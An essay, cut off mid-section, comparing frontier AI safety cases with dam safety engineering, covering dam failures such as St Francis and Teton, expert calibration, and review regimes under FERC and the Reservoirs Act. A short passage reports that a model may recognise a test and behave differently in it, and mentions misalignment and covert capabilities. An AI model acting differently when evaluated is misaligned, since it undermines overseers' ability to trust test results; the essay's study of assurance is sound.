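# What frontier AI safety cases can learn from dam safety practice

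## What must a dam owner show, and what must an AI developer show?

Dams seldom fail, but a single failure can destroy a town, so an owner has to argue that a dam is safe without being able to test it against the flood or earthquake that might destroy it. Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models began writing similar arguments only in the last few years, under names such as "safety case" and "risk report". Dam engineers have roughly a century of regulated practice, including some bad mistakes.

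### The parts of a dam and how they fail

Most dams are embankments, long mounds of compacted earth or rock. An embankment usually has a core of clay or other fine soil that slows seepage, and newer ones have filters, layers of graded sand that let water drain while holding the soil grains in place. Concrete dams resist the water by their weight (gravity dams) or by carrying its force sideways into the canyon walls (arch dams). Both kinds stand on a foundation and tie into the valley sides, which engineers call abutments. The designer has much less choice about the foundation and abutments than about the dam itself, because any cracks and soft seams are already in the rock.

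Water also needs a safe way past the dam. Low pipes or tunnels release ordinary flows, and a spillway carries floods. Many dams have two spillways. The service spillway, typically a concrete channel with gates, runs routinely. The emergency spillway is used only when the reservoir rises too high, and may be little more than a concrete sill above a bare hillside. Decades can pass before water goes over it, and until then no one has seen how the ground below behaves under the flow.

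Most breaches, openings that let water escape from the reservoir uncontrolled, result from overtopping, internal erosion, or foundation failures such as sliding.

Overtopping happens when a reservoir rises over the top of its dam, either because a flood brings in more water than the spillways can pass or because a gate jams. On an embankment dam, the overflow runs down the outer slope and strips away soil. Once it has cut a notch in the crest, the flow through the notch deepens and cuts faster, and a large part of the dam can be gone within hours. South Fork Dam in Pennsylvania failed this way in 1889. *A Decade of Learning from Our Past and Preparing for Our Future* (Mauney, Baker and colleagues, 2021) reports that the flood killed over 2,200 people. The failure remains the most devastating of any dam in American history.

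Internal erosion can cause a dam to fail without a flood. All embankment dams leak a little, and erosion begins when the seepage flows fast enough to carry soil out with it. The lost soil leaves a void that lets water flow faster, and a tunnel grows from the downstream side back toward the reservoir. Engineers also call this piping. It can start deep inside the dam, and by the time muddy water appears at the surface, the dam may be only hours from failing. The 305-foot Teton Dam in Idaho failed this way in June 1976 while its reservoir was filling for the first time, killing eleven people.

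A concrete gravity dam, by contrast, depends on friction at its base. Leaving aside any bond between concrete and rock, it stays put as long as

H < μ(W − U)

where H is the horizontal push of the reservoir, W the weight of the dam, U the upward pressure of water that has seeped beneath it, and μ the coefficient of friction. The push grows with the square of the depth, so a reservoir 10% deeper pushes 21% harder. Clogged drains raise U, and a visitor standing on the crest would notice nothing. Austin Dam in Pennsylvania slid on its foundation in 1911, and 78 people died. At St. Francis Dam near Los Angeles, in 1928, the hillside under one end gave way, with more than 400 deaths.

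Some dams, especially concrete ones, can withstand a good deal of overtopping without breaching. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that builds dams, shares a risk manual with the Army Corps of Engineers. The manual's chapter *Governance and Guidelines* (2019) treats overtopping with a breach and overtopping without one as different scenarios, and malfunction and misoperation as another. It also covers the flooding that a sound dam can cause when operators have to release more water through the spillway than the river channel below can hold.

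### How often dams fail

Engineers count failures per dam-year, meaning one dam standing for one year. The Bureau of Reclamation collects the main estimates. In 1985, Von Thun used American records to estimate about 1.4 failures per 10,000 dam-years. In 1995, Hatem estimated 2.6 per 10,000 overall, but only 1.1 for dams more than five years old. Two 1998 studies, one by Foster and colleagues and one by Douglas and colleagues, put the rate for these older dams at about 0.8 per 10,000, for both concrete and embankment dams.

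The drop in Hatem's figures is larger than it looks. If the dams in such a sample had averaged 40 years of service, an overall rate of 2.6 and a later rate of 1.1 would imply a rate of about 13 per 10,000 during the first five years, some twelve times the later one. Dams are most dangerous when new because the foundation first carries its load during the first filling, so problems with a bad site tend to appear early.

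These averages are a poor guide to any particular dam. Von Thun's figure mostly reflects earth dams under 50 feet high in the eastern United States, because there are so many of them. When he sorted dams by type, region, height, age and manner of failure, the rates for the groups with enough data typically ran from 1 to 10 per 10,000. The records include dams that no engineer designed and many years of service before modern safety laws. An owner who quotes "about 1 in 10,000" for a tall, well-engineered dam is using a rate that comes largely from small, old dams. That rate could be too high or too low, since the dam may have better construction than average but a worse foundation.

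The count also depends on how failure is defined. Mauney and colleagues report 296 dam failures in the United States between 2005 and 2019, about 20 a year, using an incident database kept by the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, a body of state regulators. With some 92,000 dams, that is roughly 2 failures per 10,000 dams a year, more than double the 1998 estimates. But the total includes the 2017 spillway failures at Oroville Dam in California, where the main embankment held. About 84% of the failures in the database were at dams whose collapse would probably have killed no one. The database is also incomplete, as Mauney and colleagues acknowledge, so the true number is higher by an unknown amount.

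### Who owns and who regulates dams

The US national inventory lists 92,075 dams with an average age of 61 years, according to FEMA, the federal emergency agency. Private owners hold 65.6% of them, local governments 20%, states 7.4% and the federal government 3.7%, according to ASDSO's *Dam Safety in the States*, but the federal dams include many of the largest. The Bureau of Reclamation owns dams that store water for the western states, the Army Corps of Engineers owns dams for flood control and navigation, and both run their own safety programs. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses and inspects most non-federal hydropower dams.

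States regulate 70% of American dams, federal agencies regulate or own 5%, and the remaining quarter have no regulator (ASDSO, 2025). Money is short even for regulated dams. John Roche, ASDSO's president, who runs Maryland's dam safety permits, said in an article from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) that a significant number of private owners cannot afford to repair their dams or take them out of service.

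Reservoir safety rules differ between the nations of the United Kingdom. In England, under the Reservoirs Act 1975, owners of large reservoirs that could endanger life must appoint independent engineers from a government-approved panel. The Environment Agency enforces this duty.

Mauney and colleagues trace how American dam regulation developed in response to disasters. No law followed the Johnstown flood of 1889. Pennsylvania passed the first state dam law in 1913, after the Austin dam failed, and California set up its program in 1929, after the St. Francis Dam failed. Federal agencies meanwhile built tens of thousands of dams with no federal law or guideline on their safety. Congress passed a National Dam Inspection Act in 1972, after a coal company's waste dam on Buffalo Creek in West Virginia failed and killed 125 people. President Nixon signed it but argued that dam safety was a matter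 for the states, and the inspections went unfunded. President Carter and Congress funded them only after Teton Dam failed, embarrassing the Bureau of Reclamation, which had built it, and a series of deadly failures followed in 1977. Today 49 of the 50 states regulate dams.

Regulators used to look mainly for dam owners' compliance with design standards and a clean inspection. Many now also want an estimate of risk, which combines the chance of a load such as a flood, the chance that the dam fails under it, and the harm that would follow. Federal agencies explain why they are or aren't acting on such an estimate in a document they call the dam safety case.

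### The AI safety case

British regulators formally introduced the term "safety case" in 1965, for the nuclear industry rather than for dams, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, assurance in hazardous industries had mostly meant following detailed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could follow every rule without asking whether the whole plant was safe. The best-known British accident was the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. Regulations that followed in 1992 required the operator of each offshore installation to submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator.

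The same regulator also influenced dam practice. The Bureau of Reclamation credits the Executive's framework as the basis for much of today's international guidance on dam risk, and traces the risk limit that many dam agencies now use to the Executive's work on oil and gas after Piper Alpha. To that extent, dam engineers and AI developers both draw on the same British regulator, though they took different things from it.

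Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The case starts with an objective, for example that a certain risk is below a stated level. Claims break the objective into smaller parts, arguments explain why the claims together establish the objective, and evidence such as test results supports the claims. The case also has a scope, meaning the conditions under which it holds. The burden of proof is on the developer, so readers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. A list of the tests a company ran is therefore not a safety case unless someone explains why passing them makes the system safe enough.

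Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case whose objective is to keep the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million per year. The argument is that the model could not do such harm even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities. The evidence consists of capability tests, attacks by outside testers and consultation with experts on where to set the thresholds for those capabilities. The scope covers a model that anyone with a free online account can use, with a monitoring system in place, and allows for a year's worth of improvement in the tools and prompts people use with it. If the improvement exceeds that allowance, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the example to illustrate the form of a safety case and do not claim that it would be adequate. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence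 that safety cases work in any industry, although practitioners mostly think they do.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in the British safety engineering tradition, think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. A traditional safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. The AI versions mostly start when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing too alarming. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing confirms only part of this. The criticism fairly describes the early literature. A dam engineer would recognise the difference too, since nobody would accept a dam based on an inspection without asking about its foundation.

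### Who publishes one in 2026

Anthropic comes closest to regular publication. It has issued Risk Reports since February 2026, when a rewritten version of its safety policy introduced them, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). Before that, it published narrower reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. Risk Reports now come out every three to six months, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), alongside a "system card" of test results for each new model.

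A Risk Report is structured like a safety case, though it isn't called one. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone undetected. Four further claims support the second of these, including claims about the company's experience with earlier models and its direct tests for misalignment. The *Risk Report* then lists limitations. The company's assessment can get worse as well as better. In its *System Card* (2026) for two models released in September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

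Google DeepMind requires safety cases for models that reach capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a "critical capability level", for example by giving serious help with a biological weapon, needs a safety case before external release. An internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

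OpenAI is at an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Developers would then have to make a safety argument well before release, which answers part of the complaint from Feakins and colleagues. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

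### The problem they share

A good record proves very little when failures are this rare. A dam would have to stand for about 30,000 years without failing for its history alone to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 per year. Meeting the target in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues this way would take 30 million years, and developers replace their models within months. Dam engineers can pool data from tens of thousands of dams and some hundreds of failures. AI developers have incidents to study but no comparable history of catastrophes. In its risk report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from chemical and biological misuse "highly uncertain" because it lacked historical and empirical data.

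Dam owners also cannot test the failure itself, because none will send an extreme flood into a full reservoir above a town. AI developers cannot test the catastrophe itself either, but they can cheaply run thousands of tests on a model and repeat them at will. However, unlike a dam, a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its August report.

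In both fields, the builders are also usually the first to judge what they built. The Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers assess dams that they designed and own, and private owners pay the engineers who assess theirs. AI developers choose the tests, run them, write the argument and decide whether it is good enough. Anthropic's Risk Reports have made more of this process visible, but they still depend largely on self-reporting, as the research institute GovAI observed in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Outsiders have begun to review the arguments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, assessed the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the report itself to work from, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it.

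## Why do capable engineers overrate their own dams?

Builders can badly misjudge their own work without being careless or dishonest. The designers of St Francis Dam, which failed in 1928, and Teton Dam, which failed in 1976, had long records of success and had seen some of the evidence against their designs.

### St Francis Dam

William Mulholland, chief engineer of the Los Angeles water bureau, taught himself engineering and became famous for the aqueduct that began bringing the city water from the Owens Valley in 1913. By the 1920s he had built about 20 dams. Almost all were embankments, and the St Francis Dam was only his second concrete dam.

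Nobody outside William Mulholland's bureau checked the design of the St. Francis Dam. Independent engineers had reviewed his aqueduct scheme in 1906, but his own staff did all the engineering for the dam, partly to save money, according to Rogers in *The 1928 St. Francis Dam Failure*. California licensed civil engineers from 1917 but exempted those who worked for cities. The staff adapted their design from a year earlier for another canyon. They may never have calculated whether the dam would be stable. According to *Who designed the ill fated St. Francis Dam*, they seem only to have compared its shape with published drawings of other dams.

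The site needed more care than that. The east side of the canyon was mica schist, a flaky rock with layers that sloped almost parallel to the canyon wall. Years earlier, Mulholland had put part of the aqueduct in a tunnel because he thought this schist was too slippery to support a channel along the hillside. The west side was a reddish conglomerate that was hard when dry. *Causes Leading to the Failure of the St. Francis Dam*, the report by Wiley, Louderback and colleagues for the governor's commission after the disaster, found that an orange-sized lump of the conglomerate usually fell apart into sand and mud within an hour of being put in water.

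Mulholland also raised the dam from 185 to 205 feet during construction without widening the base to match, so a full reservoir would push about 23% harder against it. Drainage wells relieved the upward pressure of seepage under the middle 120 feet of the dam, but there were no wells under the sides.

It is debatable how far this fell below normal practice at the time. *St. Francis Dam (California, 1928)*, a case study, compares the work with a 1923 textbook chapter by Charles Paul, an experienced dam engineer. Paul wanted an expert geologist's report, rock cores at least 20 feet deep, and grouting, which means pumping cement into cracks in the rock. Mulholland's crews drilled four or five holes, none deeper than 16 feet and all on the west side, and did no grouting. Rogers considers many of the faults fairly typical of non-federal concrete dams in the 1920s. But engineers on federal dams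 were using better methods, and a reviewer from one of those projects would probably have asked about them.

The reservoir was nearly full by the first week of March 1928. On the morning of 12 March the dam keeper, Tony Harnischfeger, saw muddy water, a possible sign of erosion, running down the slope at the west end. He telephoned Mulholland, who came with his deputy and inspected the dam for about 90 minutes. They found that the water came out of the ground clear and turned muddy only as it ran over loose fill by a construction road. They also saw leaks at the east end, but these did not worry them much. They left at about 12:30, satisfied that the dam was safe, and it broke just before midnight. The official death toll was 432, which omits an unknown number of Mexican farm workers.

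Mulholland may well have been right about the mud, but he had explained only one leak and took that to mean the whole dam was safe. Wiley and colleagues thought the west end failed first. According to the later case study, the dam first broke at the east end, where water pressure in the schist was lifting it and an ancient landslide began to move.

The Los Angeles County Coroner's jury (1928) found no crime and recommended no prosecution. It held Mulholland and his bureau responsible for misjudging the rock, but thought the public authorities had made the more fundamental error by letting him work unchecked. The jurors wrote that a great dam should not depend on "the sole judgment of one man", however distinguished he was.

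The governor's commission was less critical of dams in general. One central section of the failed dam had stayed upright, and the commissioners took this as strong evidence that concrete gravity dams are stable on good rock. But a large crack at its base showed that this section had nearly toppled too. The commissioners also had a reason to be reassuring, because California was then trying to get Congress to approve what became Hoover Dam.

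### Teton Dam

The Bureau of Reclamation, which built Teton Dam, relied on a central design office in Denver rather than on one man, and it had already built more than 300 major dams. Yet outsiders scrutinized its designs little more than they had Mulholland's.

The Bureau knew the rock was poor. The canyon walls were volcanic tuff full of open cracks, many several inches wide and some several feet. In a 1969 trial, engineers found the upper 70 feet of rock so leaky that grouting all of it would cost too much. They decided instead to cut a deep, narrow trench through this rock, pack it with soil, and inject a thin curtain of grout beneath it. For the soil they used local windblown silt, which washes away easily. According to *Fontenelle Dam, Ririe Dam, and Teton Dam*, a study that draws on interviews with former staff, the trench won a design award for saving money but later lost the award.

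The dam now depended on the trench and the grout to keep fast-moving water away from the silt, with no effective filter in case water got through. The independent panel that investigated the failure concluded in *Failure of Teton Dam* (Chadwick, Casagrande and colleagues, 1976) that some leakage was inevitable and that the designers should have made it harmless. This conclusion did not depend on hindsight, because in the same years the Army Corps of Engineers was building Ririe Dam, on similar rock nearby, with filters and was filling the cracks in its foundation with concrete. When the foundation there proved worse than expected, the Corps delayed construction for a year to redesign the dam, at a cost of over $4 million on an $11 million project.

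The Bureau had also nearly lost one of its own dams in September 1965, when water leaking through cracked rock washed out a large part of Fontenelle Dam in Wyoming. Operators opened all the outlets, lowered the reservoir by nearly four feet a day and saved the dam. Kenneth Lane, a Corps engineer who visited, traced the damage to erosion where the embankment met the rock. One Corps district then added filters to every dam it was designing or building. The Bureau's chief engineer wrote that the weak spot was in the abutment rather than the embankment, and the Bureau did not change its design practice. Many of its designers had heard of the incident but had not learned what went wrong.

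Staff at Teton had doubts as well. Inspectors thought the trench too small and steep for crews to pack the soil properly, and laboratory staff found that the silt behaved unpredictably. In 1974 someone proposed spraying concrete on the trench walls, but managers dismissed the idea and kept no record of why. They constantly reminded everyone of the tight budget. The principal designer spent a total of 16 hours at the site during construction.

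The remaining safeguard was the first filling, which the designers meant to be slow so that they could watch the dam and react. According to GAO's *Actions Needed To Increase The Safety Of Dams* (1977), a review by Congress's auditors, the Bureau let the reservoir rise up to four times faster than first approved. The main outlet for lowering the reservoir was not ready. The designers had not planned instruments to detect seepage because they were confident that the dam would resist it. Site data that might have given them a clue went to Denver through routine channels and arrived the day after the dam failed.

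The first staff to arrive on 5 June 1976, at about 7 a.m., saw signs of erosion, and the dam had breached by 11:30 a.m. GAO counted 11 deaths, while Chadwick and colleagues gave 14. The investigators never established whether the leak began in badly sealed rock or in a crack in the silt, because the flood washed away the evidence.

Chadwick's panel and GAO also disagreed about the effect of filling the reservoir quickly. The panel thought a slower rise would only have delayed a similar failure, while GAO thought nobody could know. The panel was probably right that the design was bound to leak, but a leak need not destroy a dam, as Fontenelle had shown. Slow filling, with instruments and a working outlet, might have given the Bureau weeks of warning. By the last morning, an outlet that lowered the reservoir four feet a day would have helped little.

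The Department of the Interior, the Bureau's parent department, recommended formal records of design decisions, regular site visits by designers, and an independent board to review the design and construction of each major dam. GAO found that the Corps did not always get outside review of its dams, and wanted it to do so. By 1980 the Bureau had made the changes the investigators recommended. It later set up a dam safety office and began the analysis of failure modes and risk that federal agencies now use.

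### How sure should an expert be?

Teton's designers did not put a number on their confidence, so nobody can score it, but experts did give numbers for a test near Boston in the 1970s. Researchers planned to add fill to an embankment on soft clay until the ground under it gave way, and they invited experts to predict how much fill it would take. *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions* (Hynes and Vanmarcke, 1976) compared seven experts' predictions with the result. Each expert had given a best estimate and a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true figure. The embankment failed after just under 19 feet of extra fill, and none of the seven ranges contained that figure.

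Calibrated ranges contain the right answer as often as the expert says they will, so about half of an expert's 50% ranges should contain it, and about nine in ten of their 90% ranges. One miss by a 50% range therefore proves little about one expert. If all seven experts had been calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. But they were predicting the same event from much the same data and theory, so one unexpected property of the clay could have made them all miss. The result is as much a reason to be cautious about expert agreement as about narrow ranges, but it doesn't show how often engineers are overconfident in general.

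Calibration is also not enough by itself. An engineer who says that an embankment will fail somewhere between one foot and a thousand is nearly certain to be right, and no help to anyone. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, devised a method that rewards experts for both calibration and narrow ranges. The experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers the organisers already know. For each one they give a best estimate, a low figure that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, and a high figure with a 5% chance of being too low. These three figures divide the possible answers into four bands, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The mismatch is

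2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ the share of true answers that fell in band i, and pᵢ the share that should have. A chi-squared test turns this into a calibration score, the chance that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the ranges were. Below a cut-off score, the weight is zero.

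Brown and Aspinall (2004), in *Use of expert opinion elicitation to quantify the internal erosion process*, give an example with two questions whose true answers are both 50. One expert gives the narrowest ranges in the group, 80 to 95 and 75 to 85, but both miss the true answer, so the expert gets a calibration score of 0.007 and a weight of zero. A second expert gives ranges of 40 to 60 and 45 to 58, and scores 0.36. A third has the same score but much wider ranges, 10 to 90 and 15 to 80, and gets about a tenth of the second expert's weight.

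Brown and Aspinall used the method on British embankment dams, in research for the UK government on detecting internal erosion early. Eleven people, mostly consulting engineers, answered 11 seed questions and 63 questions about leaks and erosion. They answered anonymously during the workshop, so that they could not look anything up. Most gave ranges that were too narrow. The experts had rated one another in an earlier round, and some of the well-regarded ones scored much lower on the seed questions than their colleagues expected, while some quieter ones did better.

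Five of the eleven experts received zero weight in the final weighting. The organisers partly chose that number, since they raised the cut-off as far as they could while keeping a majority of the group. Brown and Aspinall defend it by pointing out that the other six included experts with similar opinions. But 11 seed questions are few for ranking people, and the organisers had trouble finding ones that were relevant to dams but unfamiliar to the experts. Someone who is good at such questions may not be good at judging how fast a hidden leak grows. The organisers also tuned the combined estimate on the same questions they used to score it, which makes it look better than it might on new ones.

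The results were hard to check. The weighted group thought that once engineers detected serious erosion in a dam with a clay core, failure would take from under a day in the fastest 2% of cases to about four months in the slowest 2%. In a separate survey about real incidents, British dam engineers gave answers implying that three-quarters of the dams would have taken longer than four months to fail. Those answers were also opinion, because people had intervened and the dams had survived. Weighting can favour the better-calibrated experts, but it can't correct an error that they all share.

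### Where the confidence comes from

Narrow ranges are the easiest form of overconfidence to measure, but a good record causes another form. The Bureau had built hundreds of dams by much the same methods, but none had combined such erodible soil with such leaky rock, so their success was little evidence that Teton would be safe. A single dam's long service can also mislead engineers. Lawn Lake Dam in Colorado stood for nearly 80 years with a weak joint between its outlet pipe and gate valve. The builders had left out the concrete casing shown in the plans, and the site was so remote that inspectors seldom visited. The dam failed in 1982 and three people died, as *Past successful dam performance does not guarantee future successful performance* recounts.

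Engineers also get used to odd signs. At Fontenelle, the Bureau treated four smaller washouts before the big one as minor slope problems and repaired each without asking whether water was eroding the dam from inside. Engineers at Oroville came to see abnormal flows from the drains under the spillway as normal. This is easier when each sign has a ready explanation, which may even be true, as Mulholland's probably was. It helps to decide in advance which readings would call for action, and to send inspectors who have not seen the dam before.

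Engineers' commitment to a design is harder to separate from the pressures of money and schedule. Harold Arthur, the Bureau's director of design and construction, told Congress that the Bureau had never stopped a project once construction of the dam had begun. By then, admitting a mistake meant delay and expense as well as embarrassment. Designers who judged the risk more accurately might still have gone along with the plan. A reviewer with no stake in the project could have objected more easily, but only an owner willing to pay for changes would have acted on the objection.

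Human factors, including overconfidence and pressure over money or schedules, contributed to more than half of 106 dam failures and incidents, according to *The Study of Past Dam Failures and Incidents is Essential*. The figure does not separate overconfidence from pressure, and it covers only dams that failed or had incidents. Engineers at dams that held may have been just as confident.

### Why judgement remains necessary

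Engineers still need judgement. Baecher (2023) explains in the *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* that the soil at a given point under a dam has definite properties and is not random, but the engineer doesn't know those properties. Failure rates from other dams can't supply them, so probabilities about the ground are mostly degrees of belief. Baecher accepts that experts are systematically overconfident, and cites research in medicine and the social sciences where simple statistical models beat expert opinion. But such models need many similar cases with known outcomes, and a dam engineer often has one unusual site and a few dozen boreholes.

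Engineers can still check whether their beliefs follow from their evidence. Baecher gives the example of a hidden flaw that an engineer thinks has a 50% chance of existing. A survey that would find such a flaw 30% of the time finds nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the flaw is there is now

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.41

so the clean survey has lowered it only from 50% to 41%. The 50% and the 30% may themselves be judgements, but once the engineer writes them down, a colleague can dispute them.

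## Who checks the owner's engineers, and how independent are they?

Writing an estimate down helps only if someone outside the project reads it, has the records to test it and can make the owner listen. Reviewers like this check a dam throughout its life, though the owner usually pays them.

### Boards, consultants and regulators

During design and construction, the outside check on a large dam is usually a board of consultants, a small group of senior engineers and geologists who had no part in the design. FERC's licences for new hydropower dams commonly require the owner to keep a board of at least three. The members study the drawings, inspect the excavated foundation, question the designers and report after each meeting. They can catch a mistake while it is still cheap to correct. Boards also review large repairs. Within a week of the first spillway damage at Oroville Dam in 2017, FERC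 wrote to the dam's owner about a board for the emergency repairs.

A board normally disbands once the dam is in service. After that, outside scrutiny comes from the regulator's engineers and from consultants who inspect the dam every few years. The owner hires these consultants, who can spend weeks on one dam. The regulator's engineers have many dams to look after, but they can order an owner to act.

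### The federal rule for hydropower dams

In 1965, FERC's predecessor first required owners to hire independent consultants for a complete safety inspection every five years. The early reports were short, and later ones mostly repeated them, according to FERC's *Engineering Guidelines for the Evaluation of Hydropower Projects* (2021). The rule changed little between 1981 and December 2021, when FERC issued Order 880. By then, eight reviews under the old rule had missed the weaknesses in Oroville's spillways.

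The order, published as FERC's *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022), replaced Subpart D of Part 12 in Title 18 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Dam engineers call this subpart Part 12D. It covers licensed projects with a dam more than 10 metres high or a reservoir of more than 2,000 acre-feet, and any project whose failure would probably kill someone, about 750 developments in all.

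An independent consultant must be a licensed professional engineer with at least ten years' experience of dam design, construction and safety investigation. Federal regulations also exclude anyone who has acted as the owner's agent, or who has worked for the owner or its affiliates in the past two years. FERC applies the agent condition narrowly, mainly to stop people from reviewing their own work. An engineer who calculated a dam's stability for the owner could not later assess that calculation, but could join a lighter inspection that does not cover such calculations. Some owners have no dam safety engineer on staff and hire a firm to fill the role, in which case nobody from that firm may review the same dam.

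FERC makes one surprising exception to the rule by letting the design engineer, or someone from the same firm, do the first inspection of a new dam or one that has just had major repairs. FERC defends this as flexible and efficient, since the designers can set out their own analyses in the standard format, and an engineer from outside both the design and construction firms must do the next inspection. But a new dam is in its riskiest years, when an independent inspector might be most useful. The exception is easier to accept where a board of consultants has already examined the design.

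The owner chooses the reviewers, signs their contract and pays them. At least 180 days before the work starts, the owner must send FERC a plan that names the lead consultants and lists the expertise the dam requires. The review cannot begin until the director of FERC's dam safety division approves the team in writing. The director can turn down a well-qualified consultant, for instance because FERC rejected one of that person's reports in the past five years.

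Reviews still happen every five years but now alternate between a periodic inspection and a deeper comprehensive assessment, so each kind recurs every ten years. For a periodic inspection, the team reads earlier reports, inspects the dam, studies its instrument readings and looks at the owner's safety programs. The team is mainly checking whether any way the dam could fail, known or new, has begun to develop.

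In a comprehensive assessment, the team also reviews the original design, the construction records and the engineering analyses the owner relies on. It must judge whether each analysis is accurate, relevant and in line with current practice, and it must explain its reasoning rather than just state that it agrees with earlier findings. If an analysis is missing, or if the team disagrees with it in any way, the team must recommend a new one. The assessment also includes a workshop on how the dam could fail and a rough estimate of the risks, although FERC's regional engineer can waive the estimate.

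The team must also ask whether the spillways could handle floods up to the largest judged reasonably possible at the site, and what would happen if gates failed to open, debris blocked the flow or the spillway broke up. The Central Nebraska Public Power and Irrigation District, a dam owner, objected that this could lead reviewers to assume "unreasonable levels of unlikelihood". FERC kept the requirement because the spillway at Oroville had been damaged.

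FERC also checks the reviewers' preparation. At least 30 days before the inspection, they must file a preliminary report on what they learned from the records, and FERC can postpone the visit if they have not reviewed them. FERC staff usually inspect the dam with the reviewers and attend the workshops.

The team then gives its report to the owner, who has a chance to soften it before filing it with FERC. FERC warns owners not to try to influence the findings, and the team must document any request from the owner's staff to change or remove a conclusion. This record discourages blunt demands, but it may omit informal remarks.

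Within 60 days of filing the report, the owner must send FERC a plan and timetable that address every recommendation. It can propose to fix the problem, to investigate further or, with a justification, to do nothing. FERC's regional engineer can approve or modify the plan, and the owner reports on progress each year. If the owner disobeys a safety order, FERC can stop it from generating power, fine it or revoke its licence. The consultants can't compel the owner to do anything. Owners' representatives asked for an appeals board to give technical guidance, but FERC refused because its staff could already get outside advice.

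The new system is arriving slowly. FERC gave owners until the end of 2038, almost 22 years after the Oroville failures, to complete their first comprehensive assessment. It wanted to spread the work over a full ten-year cycle and allowed extra time for delays. Because of a compilation error, the report outlines FERC issued in December 2021 came partly from an outdated draft, and it did not publish the correct ones until April 2023 (FERC, *Notice of Availability of Revised Final Engineering Guidelines*, 2023).

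### Panel engineers in England

English law gives the reviewing engineer more power. Under the Reservoirs Act 1975, a government minister appoints civil engineers to specialist panels for five years at a time, after consulting the Institution of Civil Engineers, the profession's main body. An owner building or enlarging a large reservoir must put a panel engineer in charge of design and construction. Once a reservoir that could endanger life is in service, another panel engineer supervises it continuously, and an inspecting engineer examines it at least every ten years.

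The inspecting engineer can't be the owner's employee, the engineer who was in charge of construction, or that engineer's business partner or colleague. The Act has no equivalent of the American exception for designers.

If the inspecting engineer recommends a measure "in the interests of safety", the owner must carry it out by the date in the report, under the supervision of a qualified engineer. An owner who disagrees can take the dispute to a referee, who is also an engineer. Failure to comply is a criminal offence, and the Environment Agency can do the work itself and bill the owner. The engineer's recommendation therefore creates the legal duty in England, and the regulator's job is mainly to see that the owner performs it, whereas an American consultant's recommendation gains legal force only when FERC acts on it.

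This relies heavily on one person's judgement, and the owner still picks that person from the panel and pays the fee. An engineer who often orders expensive work may worry about finding clients. The minister's control over the panels counters that pressure, because engineers must consider their reappointment as well as their next contract.

Binding recommendations also don't help when the engineer doesn't recognise a danger or doesn't treat it as urgent. In August 2019, part of the spillway at Toddbrook Reservoir in Derbyshire collapsed during heavy rain, and about 1,500 people had to leave the town below. A panel engineer had inspected the reservoir nine months earlier. An official review led by David Balmforth, also an engineer, attributed the collapse to the spillway's poor design, made worse by poor maintenance.

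### Brumadinho

A much worse failure had happened in Brazil that January, at a dam recently certified as stable. Dam I, at the mining company Vale's Córrego do Feijão iron mine near Brumadinho, held back tailings, the finely ground waste left after a mine extracts its ore. Builders had raised the 86-metre dam by the upstream method, in which each new section stands partly on the tailings already behind the dam. This method is cheap, but loose, wet tailings can suddenly lose their strength and flow like a liquid, which is called liquefaction.

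Brazilian rules required mine owners to file regular declarations, signed by an engineer, that their dams were stable. Vale hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, whose Brazilian branch signed declarations for Dam I in June and September 2018.

The calculations behind them left very little margin. Engineers measure a slope's margin by its factor of safety, the strength of the material along a possible sliding surface divided by the strength needed to hold the slope up. At 1.0 the slope is about to slide. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for the case in which the tailings liquefied. Experts Vale consulted in 2017 had recommended at least 1.3.

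Another consultancy, Potamos, had calculated 1.06 and would not accept that figure as adequate. According to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale then turned to TÜV SÜD for the declaration. In a May 2018 email that investigators later obtained, a TÜV SÜD engineer told colleagues that the dam would probably not pass and that, strictly speaking, they could not sign. He expected Vale, as always, to press them on whether they would sign anyway. TÜV SÜD also had other consulting work with Vale that it could lose by refusing.

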